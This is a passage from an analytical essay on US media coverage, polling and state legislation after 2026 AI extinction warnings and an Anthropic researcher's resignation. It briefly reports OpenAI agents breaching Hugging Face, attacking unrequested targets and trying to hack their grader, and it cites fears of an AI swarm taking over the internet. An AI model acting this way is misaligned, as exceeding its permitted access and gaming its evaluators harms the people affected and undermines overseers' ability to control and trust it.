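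People disagreed about what the breach proved. Amodei argues that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Ball cites, replies that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She adds that its staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

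These accounts are compatible, because one concerns how the agents behaved and the other how the company secured them. But they point to different remedies, and a viewer who heard only that a model had "gone rogue" heard nothing about the company's security. Ball thinks the phrase shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. He makes the same complaint about the investigators' report that OpenAI commissioned. It described agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" but, according to the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, had no comparable language for the corporations.

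### Who supplied the story

The people involved made most of this public themselves. Coxon published his own accusation, his colleagues corroborated it on X, four company heads added an essay and three posts, and the president answered on his own network. At each step, reporters could quote a statement from someone with a title.

The Next Web's report on the reaction gives the views of 15 people. Eight work for AI companies or used to, five are politicians or officials, and the other two are the researchers Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio. Nobody speaks for a trade union, a consumer group or a campaign against data centres. Eleven of the 15 warn about AI or call for action, and only Michael and Marcus reject the warning. One article is a tiny sample, and a story about a resignation from an AI company will naturally quote people from AI companies. But the mix looks much like the one that Brennen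 and Nielsen found in 2018, when coverage was mostly about products. Coverage has since turned from confidence to alarm with much the same sources, as one would expect if reporters' dependence on the industry can produce either.

Bennett's indexing hypothesis only partly predicts this sequence. On a strict reading, officials open and close debate in the news. Here a 27-year-old with no public position opened the debate, and the Wall Street Journal ran the story before the senators had reacted. Livingston and Bennett later found a pattern that fits better, in which an unplanned event starts the coverage and officials then become prominent in it.

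Officials and executives did shape what came next. ABC's presenter, David Muir, began his bulletin with Trump rejecting the warnings while "three of the top AI rivals" agreed it was time to slow down. The story had become a quarrel between powerful people, with the president as its subject. The argument widened again as the industry divided over whether to coordinate a slowdown, which ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported on 16 September.

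A split among elites was not enough by itself, however. In mid-July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) column on the "AI godfathers", Amodei, Altman and Hassabis already agreed on a rough outline of regulation. The Trump administration publicly opposed it, although officials admitted in private that a completely hands-off approach would not work. This disagreement was in the open eight weeks before Coxon resigned, but it did not lead the evening news. Indexing explains the second week of the episode better than the first, and only if chief executives count as elites.

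### Five ways to end the argument

Within days, critics had offered at least five descriptions of the warnings. Each gives listeners a reason to stop asking how dangerous AI is.

Trump called the danger a hoax. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and intelligent president. Walker (2026), in *Trump Claims the Only AI "Guardrail" Needed Is Himself*, reports that he also called people who warn about AI "treasonous" and "traitors". A hoax requires people who do not believe what they say, but machine-learning researchers expressed similar concerns long before the 2026 election could have been a motive. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 5%, and at 10% when the question specified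 loss of control. The survey is evidence against the charge of deceit, but it does not settle how large the risk is, because sincere people can be wrong.

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, described the warnings as a coordinated campaign. He has spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, and he and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the panic was a "psyop", or psychological operation, timed for the midterm elections. Bonilla, who writes for a conservative media monitor, accused the press of joining in. Four rival companies did endorse the same essay within nine hours, and people who fear AI do fund research and journalism about it. But Hubinger had just said publicly that his employer, then preparing for a stock market listing, had no plan for controlling the technology. A company would be unlikely to choose that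 message for a campaign. A coordinated campaign can also be right, as the organised warnings about smoking were.

Sacks proposed a test, daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he said, "we'll know" the warnings were a political trick or a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. A bluffing company would fail this test, but so would one that was sincerely afraid and thought a rival would overtake it. Amodei makes roughly that argument about China in his essay, where he says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

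The charge of regulatory capture also came from people who want much more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. He argues that outside evaluators with desks at the company would earn a fraction of what the employees beside them earn, and would end up applying for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before its collapse, and points out that bank supervisors have power only because governments require them. Amodei does want governments to make rival companies accept evaluators, which meets part of the objection but leaves open who would pay and dismiss them. Sacks and Karpf both allege regulatory capture, but Sacks concludes that the government should ignore the companies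 and Karpf that it should police them, and neither conclusion depends on how likely extinction is.

Others called the warnings marketing, since saying that a product could end civilisation implies that it is powerful. Anthropic was weeks from a listing that could value it at $2 trillion. It had faced the same suspicion in June, when it warned that AI might soon improve itself. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he did not think the warning was a genuine call to slow down, and that Musk would never slow down. Musk's endorsement in September was therefore a surprise, though endorsing an essay did not commit him to slowing down.

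Coxon has a good answer to the marketing charge, at least for himself. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. The warnings do not seem to have worked as marketing either. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the panic, and Sacks himself demanded that Anthropic postpone its listing until somebody investigated Coxon's claims. This doesn't clear the executives, who may have misjudged the effect or may gain later from rules they can afford to follow. Axios' reporters offered another defence, that they had talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies who sounded increasingly frightened. They also told readers, fairly, that "these vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise".

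The last description of the warnings was that they distracted from present harms. Lennard thought the timing suspicious, because the executives spoke up just as people of different politics were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. Ball's list of neglected dangers includes fraud, sexual images of children and deepfakes that subvert elections. He doubts that the doomsayers are cynical, but he cites the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's point that such warnings can obscure other problems whether or not anyone intends it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such effect on individual readers. In Lichtenberg's account, anger about data centres helped the extinction warning to spread, so concern about a present harm drew attention to a distant one. A count of bulletins could settle the separate question of whether extinction took airtime from fraud that week.

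In McMullin's terms, none of these would resolve the dispute. Four of the five concern the motives of the people giving the warning, and the fifth concerns what else deserves attention. They are also much easier to report than the dispute. A presenter can say in one sentence that the president suspects a hoax, but needs several minutes to explain the argument between Amodei and Mitchell over what the breach showed.

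### Too loud, or too thin

Critics from both ends of the political spectrum accused the press of spreading panic. Fox News complained that the networks preferred forecasts to facts. Bode, a critic of corporate power, blamed media that depend on advertising and clicks, and said that words such as "corruption" and "deregulation" hardly appeared. In his later piece, he wrote that the press had falsely told the public that software had reached human-level awareness. Some bulletins may have done so, but the passages from Coxon that the Associated Press, Fortune and Axios quoted do not mention awareness. They describe systems that can hack anything and acquire power and resources, which may not require awareness.

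Bonilla's comparison is more useful than his tone suggests. He thought CBS had covered the story with more nuance than ABC and NBC that evening and had let viewers decide. If he was right, three newsrooms with the same facts and deadline made different choices, so the news did not automatically lead to alarm. But he is one viewer with a declared point of view, and a coder who doesn't know which network aired each report should repeat the comparison.

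Other critics thought the coverage explained too little. Linehan (2026) wrote in an Irish Times column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that it left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Ball thought that when Coxon answered CNN's question by citing the Hugging Face breach, the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had anything else to cite. Ball also complained that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%.

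Muir told ABC's viewers that that figure came from "a former AI researcher", but it came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and offered it as a personal view. The mistake removed the most newsworthy fact about the number, its source, and with it the most important reason for caution. Axios did better by explaining that people inside a laboratory can use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as if Boeing's head of safety had given those odds before take-off. On 18 September, WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, an episode of a radio programme about the media, spent a long segment on rival accounts, some exaggerating AI's power and others playing it down.

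The two complaints are consistent, because a bulletin that repeats a frightening number without examining its source is both too alarming and too shallow. The argument over whether people can still follow Astra's reasoning is an example of what shallow coverage leaves out. It began five days before Coxon resigned, and it bears directly on whether anyone would notice a model slipping out of control. Nolan, Huamani and The Next Web do not mention it in their reports on the resignation, and they had no obligation to, since they were writing about something else. But a reader who followed the larger story closely that week could easily have missed this smaller question, which is easier to answer.

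### What happens after the alarm

In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the American economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to domestic problems rises and falls in five stages. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle.

1. A problem exists, and experts or campaigners may be alarmed, but most people take no notice.
2. Dramatic events cause an alarmed discovery. People are also enthusiastic, because they assume that society can solve the problem if it tries.
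3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest gradually declines. Some people feel discouraged, others feel threatened or simply get bored, and another issue is usually entering the second stage.
5. The issue drops into a long twilight of occasional attention. But the laws and agencies that people created during the enthusiasm often survive, and the issue tends to get more attention than it did before its discovery.

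Downs thought that a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly, if the arrangements that caused it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting enough to hold an audience for long. Frontier AI risk meets the first condition, since nobody has yet suffered an AI catastrophe, and the second, since investors, customers and governments all gain from the technology. The third is less clear. Extinction is a gripping subject at first, but news coverage depends on new events, and most weeks there are none.

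The September episode fits the early stages fairly well, though they overlapped. Hinton, Leike and Sharma belong to the first stage. The breaches and the resignation brought the discovery, and Amodei's three steps offered hope of a solution. The drawbacks of slowing down came up the same Saturday, when Sacks and others argued that it would let China catch up. Berkowitz added that too much money was at stake for anyone simply to stop.

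Downs gave no timetable, so almost any rise and fall in attention will seem to confirm his theory. He also thought attention fades mainly because the public gets bored or discouraged, whereas under the freezing-out thesis newsrooms are the cause. A fall in coverage would be consistent with both. To separate them, researchers could check whether searches and readership fell before or after editors cut coverage, although the results would be harder to interpret if editors made cuts because they expected readers to get bored. They could also compare newsrooms that depend on clicks with newsrooms that don't.

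The only measure of fading attention in the September reports is the view count on Coxon's post. The post had 104 million views when Hopkins wrote on Wednesday, less than a day after it appeared, 142 million after about 36 hours, and more than 150 million later that week. Most of the views therefore came in the first day, which resembles King and colleagues' finding that extra discussion faded within a week. The story lasted longer than the post because executives and then the president gave reporters something new to cover.

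Counts of stories, searches and airtime are needed to show how coverage changed from October to December, because the September reports don't cover those months and an impression that the subject has gone quiet is poor evidence. The result would depend largely on the baseline. Suppose a group of newspapers ran 40 stories a week about AI and extinction in August, 400 in the week of Trump's posts and 90 in late November. Coverage would have fallen by 78% since September, which could be described as cooling, but it would still be more than double the August level. That would fit Downs's expectation that issues keep more attention after going through the cycle than they had before it. The midterm elections on 3 November complicate the count further, since they would have crowded out most other subjects for several weeks, whatever editors thought of AI.

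The search terms matter as much. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposes principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily to follow them. The main participants were therefore still arguing their case two months after the warnings. But the main word in the title is "pace", so a search for "extinction" could miss it.

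## Polls, laws and the politics of low attention

Americans voted in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, eight weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In October the AP-NORC Center asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important in their vote. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. Yet in a late September survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

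These answers are compatible. Someone who fears extinction still has only one vote and will usually cast it on prices or doctors' bills.

### Worry before and after the warnings

It is hard to tell whether the September coverage changed opinion unless the same pollster asked the same question before and after it. Few did, partly because pollsters tend to ask about AI when it is in the news. Quinnipiac's release opens by citing the recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and within about ten days of Coxon's post, Politico and CBS had both published polls on whether AI might harm people. There are therefore many figures from the weeks of alarm but few from the quiet months before to compare them with. These are some of the questions that pollsters did repeat.

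| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac) | March 2026: about the same as in September | September 2026: 53% more harm, 34% more good |
| Are you worried that technology could make your job obsolete? (Gallup, workers) | 2025: 20% | 2026: 27% |
| Are you extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment? (AP-NORC) | 2025: 41% | 2026: 53% |
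| Are you concerned that AI could end humanity? (YouGov) | 2023: 42% of liberals, 45% of conservatives | 2026: 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

Only the two Quinnipiac polls were clearly taken before and after the burst of coverage, and their results barely differed. This is a reason to doubt that two weeks of extinction stories made Americans more negative about AI in general. It is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, since someone newly afraid of losing control of AI may still find it useful for everyday tasks. Views on other aspects of AI had also been stable. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 76% trusted information from AI hardly ever or only some of the time, about the same as in April 2025.

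Job fears rose too early for the warnings to explain the increase. Gallup asks its question each August, and Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, published the result a week after Coxon resigned. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report that Democrats accounted for much of the growth in environmental concern. Data centres probably contributed more to that growth than Coxon's writing did. Americans had also been pessimistic about AI for months. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% expected its effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative and 16% expected them to be positive.

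There were still signs of movement in September. YouGov titled its report on a survey from 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). No national poll could separate how much of the rise came from the news and how much from the July breaches it described, because almost everybody heard of both at about the same time.

The difference between the following two polls does not establish that alarm about AI has backfired. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that AP-NORC put the figure at 64% in October. YouGov's three answers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people who were unsure, and a pollster who counts them separately will get lower figures from the same public. Even two identical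 AP-NORC polls of about 1,100 people, each with a margin of error of 3.9 points, would have to differ by about 5.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Headlines could also mislead. A Politico poll found that most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity, which Landymore (2026) reported under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Thinking that something could happen is much milder than being terrified of it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported, probably from the same poll, that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

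### What people would vote on

None of these pollsters asked voters to rank extinction, jobs and data centres against one another, so any ranking has to be inferred from separate questions. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that most Americans worried about models acting on their own, but more worried about misuse. The press in September dwelt on loss of control, so on this point the public had not simply adopted the coverage's emphasis.

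Among AI issues, data centres had the strongest influence on votes. In Gallup's October survey of registered voters, 30% called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. 每经网's *最新民调：美国选民对中期选举关注度创历史新高* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey, gives 50% for both the economy and health care and 47% for Iran, the leaders among 11 issues. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported data centres in their area and 8% liked them. Candidates had noticed this opposition before the extinction story broke. Garekar (2026), in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, described a Pennsylvania Democrat's advertisement in late August that compared the companies behind data centres with earlier ones that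 took what they wanted and left a mess.

Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, says in the EconoTimes report that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". People who object to a data centre can go to a planning meeting, point to a power bill and blame a councillor. Voters who fear extinction from AI have no equivalent, and in most districts they would have struggled to find a candidate to vote for or against on that issue.

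Worry about losing jobs to AI is harder to classify because it overlaps with worry about the economy. Someone who expects software to replace her may well tell a pollster that her top issue is the economy, and the poll will understate how much AI matters to her vote. But people's economic worries in the autumn were mostly about prices. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation, the most important issue for four years, had become more important than ever.

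We can't tell whether AI's 35% in October was a rise, because AP-NORC's question concerned a particular election and there is no August reading to compare it with. The figure is not negligible, though people could name several issues and most did. The fairest reading is that AI had become a real but secondary election issue, chiefly through its local and economic effects, and that the heaviest coverage extinction risk from AI has ever had did not raise AI anywhere near the price of groceries among people's concerns.

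### Quiet politics

Whether a low ranking matters depends on what politicians do when voters aren't paying attention. The American political scientist Pepper Culpepper gave an influential answer in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can cost thousands of people their jobs, but hardly anyone bases their vote on takeover law. Organised managers therefore usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power.

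Because voters ignore the subject, a politician gains nothing by mastering it or by quarrelling with business over it. The people who do master it work for the companies, which have staff to draft amendments and attend every meeting. Legislators defer to their expertise, and so do reporters, who need someone to explain the subject. Culpepper thought this deference and the companies' lobbying capacity mattered more than campaign donations. When an issue draws public attention, as executive pay did in several countries, a politician can win votes by attacking business, and lobbyists' usual tools work less well.

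He added that business is strongest when attention is low and the rules are also informal, such as a code of conduct that a committee of companies writes for itself. When attention is high and the rules are formal laws, parties fight over the issue in public. Frontier AI began under informal rules. Until late 2025, the main American rules on catastrophic risk were the safety policies that the companies had published voluntarily.

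This supplies the link to policy that the freezing-out thesis lacked. Reporters who rely on company experts help keep an issue quiet, and companies tend to win on issues that get little public attention. If the same holds for AI, laws drafted with little public attention will mostly require what companies already do, and provisions companies dislike will survive only when the public is watching.

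Culpepper's theory is less clear about who counts as "business." Managers in the countries he studied mostly agreed about takeovers, but AI companies disagree about safety law, and some of them lobby for it.

### Four state bills

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, drew the most attention of the state safety bills. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. More than a hundred people in the film industry signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it, Elon Musk supported it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it. This appears to contradict Culpepper, because the most conspicuous bill was the one that industry defeated outright.

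But a dispute can get heavy press coverage while few voters notice it. Culpepper measured salience largely by newspaper coverage, which works for a subject that stays on the front pages for months. SB 1047 got heavy coverage for only a summer, and in the technology pages. Few Californians would have known the bill's number, and Newsom ran little risk of losing votes over it, so his decision is weak evidence either way.

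Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on the advice of experts he had appointed. Large developers now have to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowers. They can be fined up to $1 million for breaking these rules or their own published framework. SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, as well as its liability for catastrophes. Before the final vote, legislators also dropped the independent audits included in a draft from the summer of 2025.

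This fits the theory fairly well, since the leading companies were already publishing frameworks and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Industry still lost something, because companies can now be fined for breaking promises they could once revise in a blog post, and several technology trade groups had wanted no state law at all.

New York's RAISE Act is an even better example. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes for six months, mostly in private. The version agreed in December cut the maximum first fine to $1 million, dropped the ban and borrowed much of California's wording, although it gave companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Someone who read only the June coverage of the votes would have had the wrong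 idea of the law.

Illinois complicates this account. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had dropped this provision, but it became law in Illinois two months before the September peak. The July breaches probably did not cause it either, because Illinois legislators normally finish their spring session by the end of May, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

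Imitation may explain more of this than attention does. Once California had a law that companies could accept, a sponsor elsewhere could copy it and add one item, and companies would struggle to call the copied part unworkable. The advocates had also become professionals, with specialised groups drafting bills and testifying. Both sides were receiving large donations. Leading the Future, a campaign fund financed partly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, began with more than $100 million and made the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The managers Culpepper studied faced no opponent with that kind of budget on their own subject.

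No known study has counted the news stories about any of these bills, so a proper test is not yet possible. Such a study would not take much work. A researcher could count the coverage of each bill month by month, list each provision that companies asked legislators to remove, and see whether the removals cluster in months with little coverage. The New York case suggests that they would. The Illinois case suggests that safety advocates can also get their way in those months, provided that they have lobbyists and companies are divided.

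The case that best fits the theory happened in Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a huge budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, later admitted she hadn't known the ban was there. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, Republican governors complained, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Hardly any ordinary voters were following the issue. The ban failed because it caught the attention of officials with staff, who had probably read about it in the news. President Trump returned to the idea that December with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

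### After the peak

The September warnings led almost immediately to calls for legislation. In Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. A year earlier, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already introduced a bill that would have required developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for evaluation, but it made no progress.

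The executive branch was already divided over regulating AI. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), drawing on reporting in the Atlantic, describes Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, as open to regulation, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted the government to stay out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut ties with Anthropic because it would not drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing. The president's "hoax" posts then made it much more awkward for cabinet members who favoured rules to say so.

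The most concrete federal action of the autumn came from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and was using powers it already had. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and had opened the inquiry during the summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

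Amodei was still asking for legislation in November. The second part of his essay on pacing AI proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He would also have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had made the same accusation in September, so the opposition had changed very little after two months of debate, although the details of the proposals had changed.

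The coverage probably caused fewer of these events than its volume in September might suggest. The state laws came first and grew out of lobbying and negotiation. The trade commission's inquiry began before coverage peaked and concerned the incidents. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, and neither was the coverage. The coverage more plausibly explains why senators who had other business spoke about extinction that week, why rival chief executives declared their positions within hours of one another, and why the president felt he had to answer. These effects on public statements may lead to effects on law, since a senator who has publicly called the race a death machine will find it embarrassing to support no legislation.

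Any push that began in September would have to last about four months to reach a legislature in full session, but in King and colleagues' newsroom experiment the extra discussion had vanished by the sixth day. California's legislature had finished for the year on 31 August, most other state legislatures meet mainly between January and early summer, and members of Congress spent October campaigning. Bills in Congress also lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

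The legislative sessions of early 2027 should help show what is driving policy. If it is incidents, new bills should concentrate on containment, hacking and the reporting of escapes. If it is the fear of extinction that the coverage spread, there should be more bills on pauses and limits to training, sponsored by legislators who had shown no interest before. If it is mainly lobbying, the first drafts will matter less than the provisions removed before a governor signs.

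### Does attention make safety partisan?

Many people who work on AI policy distrust publicity because they think it makes the issue partisan. While few voters cared about AI, Republicans and Democrats could support the same bill on testing. Once the subject dominates the news, party leaders take positions, their supporters follow, and one side has to defeat a measure that might have passed quietly. The usual example is climate change, where Brulle and colleagues found that public concern followed the statements of party politicians.

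The polls give this some support. In May the gap between the parties was small, with 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans telling YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In the survey of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The questions differ, so the gaps of nine and 24 points are not directly comparable. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers polling on extinction from both 2023 and 2026, and conservatives went from slightly more worried than liberals to 17 points less worried.

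Conservatives, however, were about as afraid as before, at 44% compared with 45%. The gap opened because liberals became more afraid over three years in which extinction was mostly out of the news, so September can account for only part of the gap. Some of the gap may also have little to do with AI. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most of the issues on Gallup's list, as one might expect of the party out of power under an unpopular president.

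Support for AI rules looks less partisan than worry about AI does. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% did not. If Republicans made up about 30% of the sample, then even if every opponent was a Republican, only three in ten Republicans would have opposed the standards. Opposition to data centres also crosses party lines, though unevenly. In the Pew survey by Kiley and colleagues, 75% of Democratic voters and 44% of Republican voters disliked officials who supported local data centres, while 14% of Republican voters liked them.

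Agreement among voters does not produce a law if politicians disagree. Democrats, whose voters worry more about AI, have won control of Congress (YouGov, 2026) and will set its agenda from January. But most bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes to reach the president. Trump remains in office until January 2029, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A safety bill that only Democrats support will therefore fail however much public attention it gets, which is the strongest part of the case against publicity.

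Those who want more attention can answer that the quiet years produced only voluntary testing agreements, a bipartisan federal bill that never came to a vote and a few state laws that lost most of their strictest clauses before passage. The theory of quiet politics predicts that record, apart from Illinois. Culpepper's later work with Jae-Hee Jung and Taeku Lee also supports the case for more attention. In experiments in six countries, news coverage of banking scandals increased people's support for stricter regulation of banks. Those scandals had an identifiable culprit and offence, as did the breaches of July, but an estimate of the odds of extinction has neither.

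The two sides may be arguing about different kinds of attention. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state laws once attorneys general and governors of both parties had noticed it, and before any president had made it a test of loyalty. If reporters had followed New York's negotiations between June and December, legislators would have had a reason to defend their fines, and the coverage need not have frightened anybody. The September coverage reached far more people with far less detail, and it gave the president an audience for his reply. On this evidence, steady reporting on particular clauses seems more likely to help safety law, but it is also the kind that newsrooms with two days and $200 for an article are least likely to produce.
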